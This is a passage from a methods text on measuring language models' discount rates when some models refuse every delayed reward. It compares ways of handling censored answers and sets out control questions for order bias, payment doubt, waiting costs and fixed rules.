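| Dropped | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Top-coded at 20% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Given their true rates, if those were all 60% | 27.9% | 9.5% |

The mean discount rate of all ten models is 3.9% + 0.4m, where m is the mean rate of the four censored models. The answers show only that m is above 20%, so the overall mean is above 11.9%, but they don't set an upper bound.

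### Dropping, top-coding and midpoints

Dropping the censored models leaves out the least patient ones, as in the earlier ten-model example. Studies of people often drop censored participants anyway. *Choosing Money over Drugs*, a study of cocaine users, analysed discounting only in participants who switched between options, though it kept the others in its brain-imaging analysis. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* excluded seven participants because the software could not fit a rate to their choices.

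Dropping the items without a switch can reverse the direction of a result. In its default role, Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questionnaire items when it gave one-word answers, but on only 10 when it reasoned first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model more present-biased, yet the mean discount rate k they report falls from 0.076 to 0.043. These means appear to include only the items with a switch, since the others have no k to average.

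The published examples make it plausible that, in all 17 items with missing switches in the reasoning condition, this model refused the delayed reward even at the cap of 20 times the immediate reward. If so, each refusal implies a k of at least 19/186, or 0.102, because the longest delay in the questionnaire is 186 days. Counting every refusal at that minimum raises the mean k from 0.043 to 0.080. The median over all 27 items becomes at least 0.102, compared with a published median of 0.037 for the ten items on which the model switched.

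A censored answer has no midpoint, so a researcher who uses midpoints has to drop the censored models or make up a value for them. In the ten-model sample, assigning them 30% would give a mean of 15.9%, and assigning them 40% would give 19.9%.

### When the data identify a median

Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if enough data of the same kind would determine it exactly. In the earlier eight-model example, the median does not depend on the censored rates, because the two middle models, at 7% and 12%, both switched. In general, the data identify a quantile if it lies below the ceiling. With 40% of the models censored at the top, the data identify the 25th percentile and the median but not the 75th percentile, which could be any rate above 20%.

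If the 12% model had also refused everything, one of the two middle rates would be unknown, and the median could be anything from 13.5% up. In such cases, the share of models above a given rate is often more useful than the median. Here, the answers would still show that half of the models have rates above 20%.

A summary table can include a median that the data don't identify. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung gave language-model agents a version of the marshmallow test, a classic experiment on children's patience. An agent could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. About 82% waited until the end. These agents' times are censored, and because they are a majority, the median time to taking the marshmallow lies beyond the last step. The paper nevertheless reports a median of 17.0 steps.

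The text attributes the median of 17 steps to the agents that gave in, but the paper's other figures imply that those agents lasted fewer than five steps on average. A median of 17 would require an average of at least 8.5. The number is most likely an average of the medians from the 512 experimental conditions, with the last step used as the median wherever most agents waited. An earlier study with the same design, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, has the same problem. It reports a median of about 14.8 steps, although 75.9% of agents persisted to the end.

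Bogdanov and colleagues also report a "restricted mean" of 16.47 steps. This is a top-coded average too, but its definition makes the limit explicit, so readers can interpret it correctly.

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range without fixing its value. For interval data, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on any summary that respects stochastic dominance, such as a mean or quantile. Such a summary can't fall when every rate stays the same or rises. The lower bound uses the lowest value in each interval, and the upper bound uses the highest. The upper bound on the mean is finite only if the researcher assumes a maximum possible rate. With a maximum of 100%, the ten models' mean discount rate lies between 11.9% and 43.9%. With a maximum of 1,000%, it could be as high as 403.9%.

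### Interval regression and the shape of the tail

A researcher who wants a single estimate of the mean can assume a shape for the distribution of rates and fit it to the answers. Let F(r) be the share of models with a discount rate of r or less. A model with a bracket from a to b contributes

F(b) − F(a)

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under the assumed distribution. A model that refuses everything up to a ceiling c contributes

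1 − F(c)

The researcher multiplies the contributions and chooses the distribution that maximizes the product. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) treats the second expression as a special case of the first, with b at infinity. A censored model therefore counts as having a rate above c, and the researcher doesn't have to invent an exact rate for it.

Interval regression adds explanatory variables, so the centre of the distribution can depend on, for example, a model's size or the wording of the prompt. Those effects are estimated from the same likelihood. Stata's *intreg* command fits this kind of regression and accepts exact values, brackets and answers censored at either end in one dataset.

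The assumed shape of the upper tail determines how far above the ceiling the censored models lie. Here are four common distributions fitted to the ten-model sample:

| Assumed distribution | Fitted median | Fitted mean | Share of models above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15% | 15% | Practically none |
| Lognormal | 13% | 21% | 2% |
| Log-logistic | 12% | 26% | 3% |
| Pareto | 11% | Infinite | 12% |

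All four distributions are fitted to the same ten answers. The fitted Pareto distribution has such a thick tail that its mean is infinite. It also has the highest likelihood, partly because it starts exactly at the lowest observed rate. The normal distribution has the lowest likelihood and implies that about 9% of models have negative discount rates. Goodness of fit can rule out a distribution that misses the observed rates, but it can't test the curve above 20%, where there are no observed rates to compare it with.

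Estimates from real data are also sensitive to the assumed distribution. In *On using interval response data in experimental economics*, McDonald, Stoddard and Walton (2018) refitted the discount rates of 268 Danes from the experiment by Harrison, Lau and Williams. The average rate was 28.3% under a normal distribution, 27.9% under a generalized gamma and 51.1% under a skewed distribution with a thick right tail. The last average is above the highest rate on the Danish lists, 50%.

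In this case the researchers had good grounds for choosing the generalized gamma distribution, because it fitted much better than the other two and excludes negative rates. Some conclusions also depended on the choice. Longer education was associated with a discount rate 9.2 percentage points lower under the normal distribution and 11.1 points lower under the generalized gamma, but only 2.2 points lower under the thick-tailed distribution, where the difference was not statistically significant.

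### Turnbull's estimator

Turnbull's 1976 estimator requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of discount rates. It divides the range of rates into cells at the offered rates and finds the share of models in each cell that makes the observed answers most likely. The usual method starts with a guess at the shares, splits each answer among the cells it covers in proportion to the current shares, and adds up the pieces in each cell to get new shares. It repeats the last two steps until the shares stop changing.

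When every model sees the same list and switches at most once, the brackets don't overlap, so the estimate is a count of the models in each bracket. In the ten-model sample, six models have discount rates below 20%, in the brackets where they switched, and four have rates above 20%. The share of models with rates above 30% could be anything from zero to 40%.

The method does more when lists differ. Suppose another ten models get offers up to 60%. Six switch below 20%, two between 20% and 40%, one between 40% and 60%, and one refuses everything. Of the eight models above 20% in the combined sample, the longer list has located four, in the ratio 2:1:1. Turnbull's estimator divides the other four in the same ratio:

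| Discount rate | Models located there | Share after dividing the four censored at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 12 | 60% |
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 20% |
| 40% to 60% | 1 | 10% |
| Above 60% | 1 | 10% |

This is reasonable if the two groups of models are similar. The division would have no basis if the first group were small open-weight models and the second were frontier models.

Even with many models, the estimator recovers the distribution only at the offered rates. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) explains that the likelihood does not determine the distribution's shape inside a cell, so drawing a smooth curve through the cells adds an assumption. When brackets overlap, the estimate can also look more precise than the data are. *Gone with the Record* (2022) proves that the estimator can give weight only to cells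 that run from the lower end of one bracket to the upper end of the same or another bracket. If one model's rate lies between 0% and 10% and another's between 5% and 15%, the estimator puts both between 5% and 10%, although either rate could lie outside that range.

*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the share of cases above each value instead of a single curve. These bounds always contain Turnbull's estimate and are no wider than the bounds from every possible way of filling in the censored values. The narrower range depends on an extra assumption about where the censored values lie relative to the others.

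Varying the offers between models can help show where discount rates fall within each cell. *Modelling with sensitive variables*, which studies data that people report in bands, such as wages, finds that five or ten different sets of bands are enough for meaningful estimates. For discount rates, at least some of the lists would need a higher ceiling, because ten lists that all stop at 20% can't distinguish between rates above 20%.

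### A choice model with no best estimate

The methods above estimate a distribution over many models. Researchers also fit a discount rate to one model's choices, usually with a logit choice model, which allows for random answers. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* uses a typical version for people. With exponential discounting, the probability of choosing S now over X in T years is

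P(now) = 1/(1 + exp(β(X·exp(−rT) − S)))

where β measures how strongly choices respond to a difference in value. The software looks for the r and β that make the observed choices most probable.

If every choice was immediate, it can't find them. Raising r lowers the present value of every delayed reward, which makes every immediate choice more probable, so whatever rate the software tries, a higher one fits better. The next table gives the probability of 20 immediate answers to the one-year list from $101 to $120 at three values of β:

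| Discount rate | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 75% | Over 99.99% |
| 50% | 46% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 100% | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Every column rises towards the bottom, but the increases soon become negligible. Raising β also improves the fit when the rate is above the list's maximum of 18.2%. A model with a rate of 20% that responds sharply to money (a high β) is therefore almost indistinguishable from one with a rate of 1,000%.

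This is an extreme case of what statisticians call separation, in which some rule predicts every outcome in the data, here the rule "always choose the immediate reward". *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* cites a proof by Albert and Anderson that logistic regression has finite maximum-likelihood estimates only if the data are not separable.

Software often returns a number anyway. It stops when the fit improves by less than some threshold, when it reaches its maximum number of steps, or when r reaches a limit the researcher has set. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) warn that estimates from separated data can vary considerably between programs because their stopping rules differ. They also point out that discarding separated datasets from a simulation removes those with the strongest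 effects. Discarding every language model whose fit fails would likewise remove the most impatient ones.

One remedy is Firth's correction, which penalizes the fit so that logistic regression always gives finite estimates. It works well when separation happens by chance in a small sample. But if a model always takes the immediate reward, the penalty determines how far the estimated discount rate lies above the highest rate the choices can measure.

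A Bayesian prior has the same effect, and its influence is easier to calculate. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* used a prior for people centred on a k of 0.02 per day, with a spread of 2.5 on the logarithmic scale. If that spread is a standard deviation and the choices contain no random errors, a model that chose $100 now over $120 in a year has a k of at least 0.00055. Combining that bound with the prior gives a median estimate of 0.025. With a prior centred on 0.002 instead, the median would be 0.0053, about a fifth as large.

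### Comparing models and prompts

If two models both refuse every delayed reward, we can't tell from their answers which is more impatient. Top-coding assigns them the same discount rate, which a reader could mistake for a finding that they are equally impatient.

Ceilings also distort experiments on prompts. Suppose a prompt stresses urgency, and the researcher tests four models with and without it, again on a list that stops at 20%:

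| Model | True rate, ordinary prompt | True rate, urgent prompt | Change after top-coding | What the answers establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 16% | +8 points | +8 points |
| B | 15% | 30% | +5 points | At least +5 points |
| C | 25% | 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| D | 50% | 25% | 0 | Nothing |

The urgent prompt doubles the discount rates of A, B and C, but top-coding makes the effect look smaller for B than for A and absent for C. A researcher might conclude that urgency affects impatient models less, when in fact the list can't measure rates above its maximum. The list also doesn't show that Model D became much more patient.

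Interval regression handles the comparison better because it treats B's urgent answer as a lower limit. It can still fail to produce a finite estimate if every model refuses every offer under the urgent prompt, because a larger prompt effect then always fits at least as well. *On estimation for accelerated failure time models*, a simulation study of a related censored regression, found infinite estimates for a binary variable in this situation. With 50 cases and 80% censoring, the fit failed 26% of the time.

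The remedy is to raise the ceiling before testing the prompts, until most models switch well below it under the ordinary prompt. If that isn't possible, the researcher can compare the share of models above 20% under each prompt. This comparison uses every answer correctly, but it can't detect changes in a model that stays above the ceiling.

### Children's discount rates and graduation

In the reanalysis by Fankhauser and Peled described earlier, a link between discount rates and high-school graduation became inconclusive. Their reanalysis also shows how much each kind of uncertainty matters. In the original study, Castillo, Jordan and Petrie (2018) gave children 20 choices between $49 in one month and a larger amount in seven months. They then replaced each child's 7.35-percentage-point bracket with its midpoint.

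Fankhauser and Peled asked which effects of the discount rate on graduation were compatible with at least one placement of all the children's rates within their brackets. They call this the sharp identified set, because it leaves out every effect that the data and the regression model together rule out. They assume nothing about where in the brackets the rates lie, or whether that position is related to graduation.

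The standard analysis of 547 children gives an effect of −0.086, which means that a rate 100 percentage points higher goes with a chance of graduating on time about 8.6 points lower. The 95% confidence intervals without other control variables are:

| Treatment of the discount rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Midpoints, standard method | −0.152 to −0.020 |
| Midpoints, new method | −0.194 to 0.000 |
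| Anywhere in the bracket, new method | −0.226 to 0.020 |
| Also anywhere between first and last switch, if a child switched repeatedly | −0.446 to 0.160 |
| Also including children with unknown graduation status | −0.471 to 0.439 |

The brackets account for slightly less than half of the widening between the first and third rows. The rest comes from the new method, which gives wider intervals even when it treats the midpoints as exact. When Fankhauser and Peled add the original study's control variables, the new method's interval includes zero even with midpoints alone. So the evidence for a link is weaker than it looked, but a negative effect of the original size is still well inside the interval.

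Repeated switching added more uncertainty than the width of the brackets. Castillo and colleagues had converted children's inconsistent answers into patterns with one switch. Letting those children's rates lie anywhere between their first and last switches instead made the interval more than twice as wide.

A larger sample doesn't solve the midpoint problem, because it makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Fankhauser and Peled simulated data in which the true value always lay at the top of its bracket, so midpoints were consistently too low. The standard method's 90% confidence regions contained the true value 75% of the time with 500 observations and only 9.9% of the time with 5,000.

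They also estimated that making every bracket 80% narrower would shorten the confidence interval by 7.1%, while measuring 80% of the children exactly would shorten it by 19.4%. Exact measurement is easy for language models that switch, since a search can narrow their brackets to almost nothing. Models that never switch are harder to include because the method requires every variable to have a finite range. A researcher would have to assume a maximum discount rate for them.

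### What a study should report

A study should list both amounts and both dates for every offer, and give the ceiling at each delay with its unit, so that readers can work out which rates the test could have detected. It should also report how many answers were censored at each delay, with separate counts for models that always took the immediate reward and models that always waited.

The raw choices matter more than any fitted rate because other researchers can analyze them differently. For each offer, a study should publish how often the language model chose each option and the order in which the options appeared. A study that fits a choice model should also state the limits on r or k, any prior or penalty, and how many estimates ended up at a limit.

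Finally, a study should report its results using more than one way of handling censored answers. In a study of patients with substance use disorders, Ahn and colleagues reported results both for all 35 patients and without those whose k had reached the cap of 0.1. Dropping people at a cap is a poor choice for the main estimate, but the comparison shows how much those people affect the estimate.

A report on the ten invented models could read: "Four of the ten models chose $100 now over every offer of up to $122.14 in a year, so their rates are above 20%. The median rate is 9.5%. The mean is at least 11.9% and has no upper bound without further assumptions. It is about 21% if rates follow a lognormal distribution and 26% if they follow a log-logistic one."

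## Other reasons a model may always take the immediate reward

A model's refusal of a delayed reward puts a lower bound on its discount rate only if the model weighed the size of that reward against the wait. If something else caused the refusal, the formula still gives a number, but it does not measure discounting.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most of the prompts also gave a deadline for judging the outcome. With deadlines from six months to five years, Claude Opus 4.7 took the $20,000 in all 384 prompts. Turning down $500,000 for $20,000 that arrives nine and a half years sooner implies a discount rate of at least ln(25)/9.5, or 33.9%. But when the prompt gave no deadline, the same model took the $500,000 every time. The deadline is the obvious explanation for the refusals, since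 a payment in ten years arrives after even the five-year deadline.

Most prompts contain no such clue, so a researcher has to look for other causes with extra questions.

### A rule that ignores the amounts

A model may prefer the earlier payment whatever the two amounts are, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. In the first version of their study, *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered it 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number one to 36 months later. The larger rewards corresponded to annually compounded interest rates of 5% to 200%. At the longest delay, they ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens.

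Over 138,600 choices in 22 languages, GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. Within the same language and delay, an extra 1,000 tokens raised the chance of waiting by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But GPT-3.5 waited about 30% of the time when the delay was under a year and about 12% when it was longer. Every delay came with the same interest rates, so an exponential chooser would have waited about equally often at all of them, and a hyperbolic chooser would have waited more often at the long ones.

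GPT-3.5 could tell the amounts apart, though not reliably. When both rewards arrived in the same month, it picked the larger one 74% of the time. Goli and Singh call this pattern lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words, because the date comes first and the amounts matter only when the dates are equal. Both payments were always at least a month away, so the word "now" can't have triggered the rule.

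In the revised paper, they write that the GPT-3.5 data are "not suitable for estimating a discount rate". Suppose a researcher estimated one anyway. Take a chooser that picks the delayed reward 22% of the time whatever its size, and offer it $100 now or a larger amount in a year, in $1 steps from $101:

| Top offer | Rate from counting delayed choices | Rate from best fit |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 14.5% | 18.2% or more |
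| $200 | 57.7% | 69.3% or more |
| $1,000 | 208% | 230% or more |

Every row has the same chooser but a different list of offers. The counting method places the switch 22% of the way down from the top offer, whatever that offer is. The best-fit method finds no switch, because fewer than half of the answers at each amount are for the delayed reward.

A logit choice model does no better. At a very high discount rate, every delayed reward is worth almost nothing today, so the logit model predicts the same share of delayed answers at every amount, and a suitable β makes that share match the observed 22%. Apart from chance variation, the best-fitting rate is therefore infinite, even though the chooser sometimes waited.

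The revised paper also tested GPT-4, which did not disregard the amounts in the same way. Its estimated discount rate was near 200% a year, higher than the rates measured in people. But the offers also stopped at 200%, so the estimate has little or no data above it and depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. GPT-4 also became more patient when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

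A researcher can detect a fixed rule by holding the dates constant, raising the delayed reward and checking whether the model chooses it more often. Most of the newer models that Fish and colleagues tested pass this check, since they switch from the immediate to the delayed reward within the lists.

However, the check works only with offers on both sides of the switch. In the prompts without a deadline, GPT-5.4 took the ten-year reward 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. Two small Qwen models took it at least 94% of the time at every amount. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the size of the reward is "largely inert" for most models. But any model with a discount rate below 16.9% would prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. A model with a rate of 8% would take the ten-year reward at all three amounts and look just as unresponsive,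 so the test should have included smaller delayed rewards.

### What reversing the order reveals

The same prompts without a deadline show how much the order of the options can matter. Here is how often five of the models chose the ten-year reward:

| Model | Short-term option listed first | Long-term option listed first | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
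| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second. It always chose the long-term option when that was listed second, but took the earlier money 77% of the time when the long-term option was listed first. The combined figure of 62% therefore looks like a mild preference for waiting, and a researcher who tested only one order could have mistaken the effect for perfect patience or a strong preference for earlier money.

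Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as "pure order bias", which slightly overstates it. Haiku chose the long-term option in both orders for 23% of the matched pairs of prompts, and never chose the short-term option in both. So it leans somewhat towards waiting, though its position bias largely hides this. A forced choice also can't distinguish a model that ignores the options from one that values them about equally and chooses by position. *Sparks of Rationality* allows for ties in its order-swap test by accepting "Indifferent" as an answer, for example when the choice is between $100 today and $105 tomorrow.

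Position bias alone can't make a model take the immediate reward every time if the researcher reverses the order of the options in half the trials. A model that always picks the first option would then take the immediate reward exactly half the time. In a test with a fixed order, position bias can easily produce an unbroken run of immediate choices.

A combined share near 50% is harder to interpret. When the deadline was two years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year reward 50% of the time, but in every matched pair its answer changed when the order of the options did. A researcher who defines the switch point as the amount at which a model picks each option half the time would mistake this for exact indifference.

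Averaging over the two orders can also hide a wide gap between their switch points. Suppose a model choosing between $100 now and a larger amount in a year starts waiting at $105 when the delayed option comes first and at $115 when it comes second. The combined share of delayed answers is then 50% for every offer from $105 to $114, so the best-fitting rate could be anything from about 4% to 14%. On the list from $101 to $120, the reliability score of Fish and colleagues would be 0.75, which would indicate a problem without identifying the cause. Reporting the two orders separately would show that the answers depend on order.

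### Waiting costs and doubt about payment

A chooser may dislike having to wait at all, for instance because someone has to remember the payment and check that it arrived. Suppose this is worth c dollars, whatever the length of the wait. Refusing X in T years for S now then implies

(X − c)·exp(−rT) ≤ S

r ≥ ln((X − c)/S)/T

With a cost of $5, the delayed $105 is worth $100 net, so choosing $100 now over $105 in a month implies only that r ≥ ln(100/100)/(1/12) = 0. The choice is then consistent with no discounting, whereas ignoring the cost would imply a discount rate of at least 58.5%.

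Doubt about payment has a similar effect. If the delayed payment has a chance p of arriving and the immediate one is certain, the chooser compares pX·exp(−rT) with S, and the bound becomes ln(pX/S)/T. The next table applies both adjustments to the best offer on each of the four lists that Fish and colleagues used, along with a third adjustment for value that grows with the square root of money:

| Refused offer, against $100 now | Original bound | $5 cost of waiting | 5% chance of non-payment | Square-root value |
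|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 in 1 month | 58.5% | 0% | Below 0% | 29.3% |
| $115 in 6 months | 28.0% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| $120 in 1 year | 18.2% | 14.0% | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| $250 in 5 years | 18.3% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 9.2% |

Short delays give the highest bounds, but those bounds are also the most sensitive to a fixed cost or a fixed doubt. A small amount of either removes the one-month bound but barely changes the five-year one.

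This may explain why Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discount rate was 24.8% at one month but 9.0% at five years. A constant rate of 8.8% plus a waiting cost of $1.35 reproduces the switch points at both delays almost exactly. Its predictions for the delays in between are slightly low, at $105.86 for six months and $110.57 for one year, compared with actual switches at about $106.40 and $112.75.

Doubt that grows with the delay is harder to separate from discounting. If the risk of non-payment is h per year, the chance that the money arrives is exp(−hT), and a refusal implies

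r + h ≥ ln(X/S)/T

The choices bound only the sum of the discount rate, r, and the perceived annual risk of not receiving the delayed reward, h. A chooser with a 20% discount rate who sees no such risk gives the same answers as one with a 5% rate who sees a 15% annual risk.

Models' explanations mention such doubts. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, it cited the risk of default. Goli and Singh used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to sort GPT-4's explanations into three themes: risk and uncertainty, alternative investments, and urgent needs. As the delay grew, GPT-4 wrote less about alternative investments and more about risk and uncertainty. As the interest rate rose, it again wrote less about alternative investments, but more about urgent needs.

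Those explanations may not describe what caused the choices. The shift towards urgent needs could mean that GPT-4 leaned towards the earlier payment anyway and produced whichever argument still sounded plausible. Some explanations are also inconsistent. Qwen3-8B, in the role of a heroin user, took $69 now over $1,380 in 91 days, and gave both buying drugs and avoiding relapse as reasons. Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard much of this kind of reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-4B as confabulation, a justification the model makes up after choosing.

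A model's stated reason is more useful as a hypothesis to test than as an explanation. If the model says the later payment might not arrive, the researcher can repeat the offer with both payments guaranteed. If it mentions the trouble of waiting, the researcher can raise the amounts from $100 and $105 to $1,000 and $1,050, because trouble worth $5 matters much less when waiting earns an extra $50.

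### Curved value and market interest rates

Suppose the value of an amount x is x raised to the power ρ, so that ρ = 1 makes value proportional to money and ρ = ½ gives the square root. Refusing X for S now implies

X^ρ·exp(−rT) ≤ S^ρ

r ≥ ρ·ln(X/S)/T

The bound shrinks in proportion to ρ at every delay. Multiplying both amounts by ten doesn't reveal ρ, because the formula depends only on their ratio, but offering a gamble against a certain amount can. A chooser with ρ = 1 needs a 50% chance of at least $200 to give up a certain $100, while a chooser with ρ = ½ needs a 50% chance of at least $400.

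*Sparks of Rationality* estimated ρ from gambles for Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and found it close to 1, so the correction for that model would be small. Prompts that told the model to act afraid lowered ρ, which suggests the correction could vary with the role the model plays. A researcher would also have to assume that the curve from gambles applies to delays, an assumption economists dispute even for people.

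Market interest rates are a separate problem that affects only choices over money. Someone who can save at 5% annual interest and borrow at 8% should take $100 now over $103 in a year even if they are perfectly patient, because the $100 would grow to $105 in savings. They should also take $120 in a year over $100 now even if they are very impatient, because they could borrow $111 against it to spend now. Their patience affects the choice only when the delayed offer is between $105 and $108, and outside that range the choice depends on the interest rates they face.

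Ordinary savings rates are too low to explain why a model would refuse $120 in a year, but credit card rates are high enough. Someone who owes $100 on a credit card at 25% would owe $125 after a year, so paying off the debt with $100 now is better than receiving $120 later. A model that assumes its user has such a debt might refuse every delayed amount on the one-year list on the user's behalf. A low measured rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. A model that switches at 7% may have a discount rate of 7%, or it may be applying a typical investment return it learned from financial writing.

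The test is to state in the prompt that the user has no debts and can save and borrow at a given rate, then vary the rate. If the switch point moves one for one with the stated rate, the model is treating the question as a finance problem.

### Answers that do not fit any discount rate

To relate each model's choices to the delay and the premium for waiting, *Sparks of Rationality* fitted

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂m)))

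where d is the delay and m the premium, as a share of the sooner reward. The model is indifferent when the expression in the inner brackets equals zero, so the premium it requires is

m = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂

Under any standard discounting formula, a longer delay should require a larger premium, which corresponds to a negative b₁ and a positive b₂. Qwen3-8B behaved this way, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for a longer delay, even with reasoning switched on, so its answers don't correspond to a discount rate.

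This failure concerns delay rather than amount. A researcher who raises the amounts at a single delay can still learn about that delay from what Qwen3-4B refuses there, but those refusals can't support a rate that applies to other delays. The fitted formula can also only rise or fall steadily with the premium, so it would miss the reversal if a model accepted moderate premiums and rejected enormous ones.

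People also produce patterns that look like discounting when no delay is involved. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) gave people tasks that required calculations similar to those for valuing delayed payments, but without the delay. The answers showed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people find delayed payments hard to evaluate and make systematic mistakes, which an analyst can mistake for a preference about time.

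A similar task for a model could offer $100 or a payment of $120 that shrinks by 1% twelve times, both payable today. The shrinking payment is worth $106.37, so a model that takes the $100 has either miscalculated or avoided the complicated option. Miscalculation is probably a minor problem for recent models, since they accurately applied a stated interest rate in tests by Fish and colleagues. It also tends to produce scattered errors rather than an unbroken run of immediate choices. But consistent avoidance of complicated options could produce such a run, and a test in which the later reward is always the complicated one would not distinguish this from a preference for immediate rewards.

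### What a stable tendency predicts

One could reply that the cause doesn't matter. If a model reliably takes the immediate reward, anyone who relies on it should expect it to keep doing so, whether the cause is discounting, doubt that the payer will pay, or a rule about dates. Fish and colleagues take a similar view of their own tests, which aim to measure what models do rather than what they ought to do.

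The reply works for choices that closely resemble the test. A model that took $100 over $105 in a month in every trial, in both orders, will very likely do so again when it gets the same prompt. It doesn't justify calling the result a discount rate, because a discount rate also makes predictions about other amounts and other dates. Here are four choosers that would all take $100 now over $105 in a month, along with what each would do in four new situations:

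| Cause of the refusal | $1,000 now or $1,050 in a month | $100 now or $105 in a month, guaranteed | $100 in 12 months or $105 in 13 | $100 now or $1,000 in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 60% | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | Later |
| $6 cost of any wait | Later | Sooner | Later | Later |
| 6% doubt about any delayed payment | Sooner | Later | Later | Later |
| Always takes the earlier payment | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner |

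No two rows match, but the original refusal is consistent with all of them. The refusal therefore doesn't show which row applies, and someone would need to know that to predict how the model would handle a pension or a long investment.

The tendency may also be less stable than it looks. GPT-3.5 took the later reward 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% of the time in Russian, so even a forecast of its behaviour would have needed to specify the language. In the experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, some models' share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points when the prompt described a different decision-maker or stressed a different way of thinking.

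### Control questions

Six kinds of control question can separate most of these explanations. The examples assume that a model has refused $120 in a year for $100 now:

| Control | Example | Answer if the model discounts at a constant rate | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | $100 now or $100 in a year | $100 now | A pull towards waiting for its own sake |
| Equal delays | $100 or $120, both in a year | $120 | The model ignores or misreads the amounts |
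| Reversed order | The original offer with the options swapped | $100 now | Position bias |
| Stated interest rate | The original offer, with an instruction to apply a rate of 5% | $120 later | The model can't or won't apply a rate |
| Guaranteed payment | The original offer, with both sums already held by a bank | $100 now | Doubt about payment |
| Delay before both | $100 in a year or $120 in two years | $100 in a year | A waiting cost, doubt about any delayed payment, or present bias |

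Offering the same amount sooner or later can't show whether a model always takes the earlier payment, because anyone who discounts should also choose $100 now over $100 later. It does show when a model makes the opposite mistake and waits for no extra money. Qwen3-8B, for example, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 and described the wait as practice in impulse control.

A model that passes the equal-delay question may still follow a fixed rule when the delays differ. GPT-3.5 usually picked the larger reward when the dates matched, but ignored the amounts when the dates differed. The question with a stated interest rate is a better test for a fixed rule, as long as the delayed option is sometimes the right answer. Passing it shows only that the model can weigh amount against delay when told to.

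If the model accepts the $120 once both payments are delayed, it originally refused at least partly because the $100 was available immediately, and the guaranteed-payment question can help show whether doubt about payment was the reason. If it still takes the earlier sum, both a constant discount rate and a rule about dates remain possible. Only a larger delayed reward can distinguish them, because a model with a finite discount rate will accept a delayed reward that is large enough.

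A high reliability score doesn't replace the control questions, because a model that refuses a whole list gets a perfect score. The original offer and the five control questions other than reversed order would take 240 prompts if each were asked 20 times in each order. The researcher should use the same role, language and answer format as in the main test, since each can change the model's choices.
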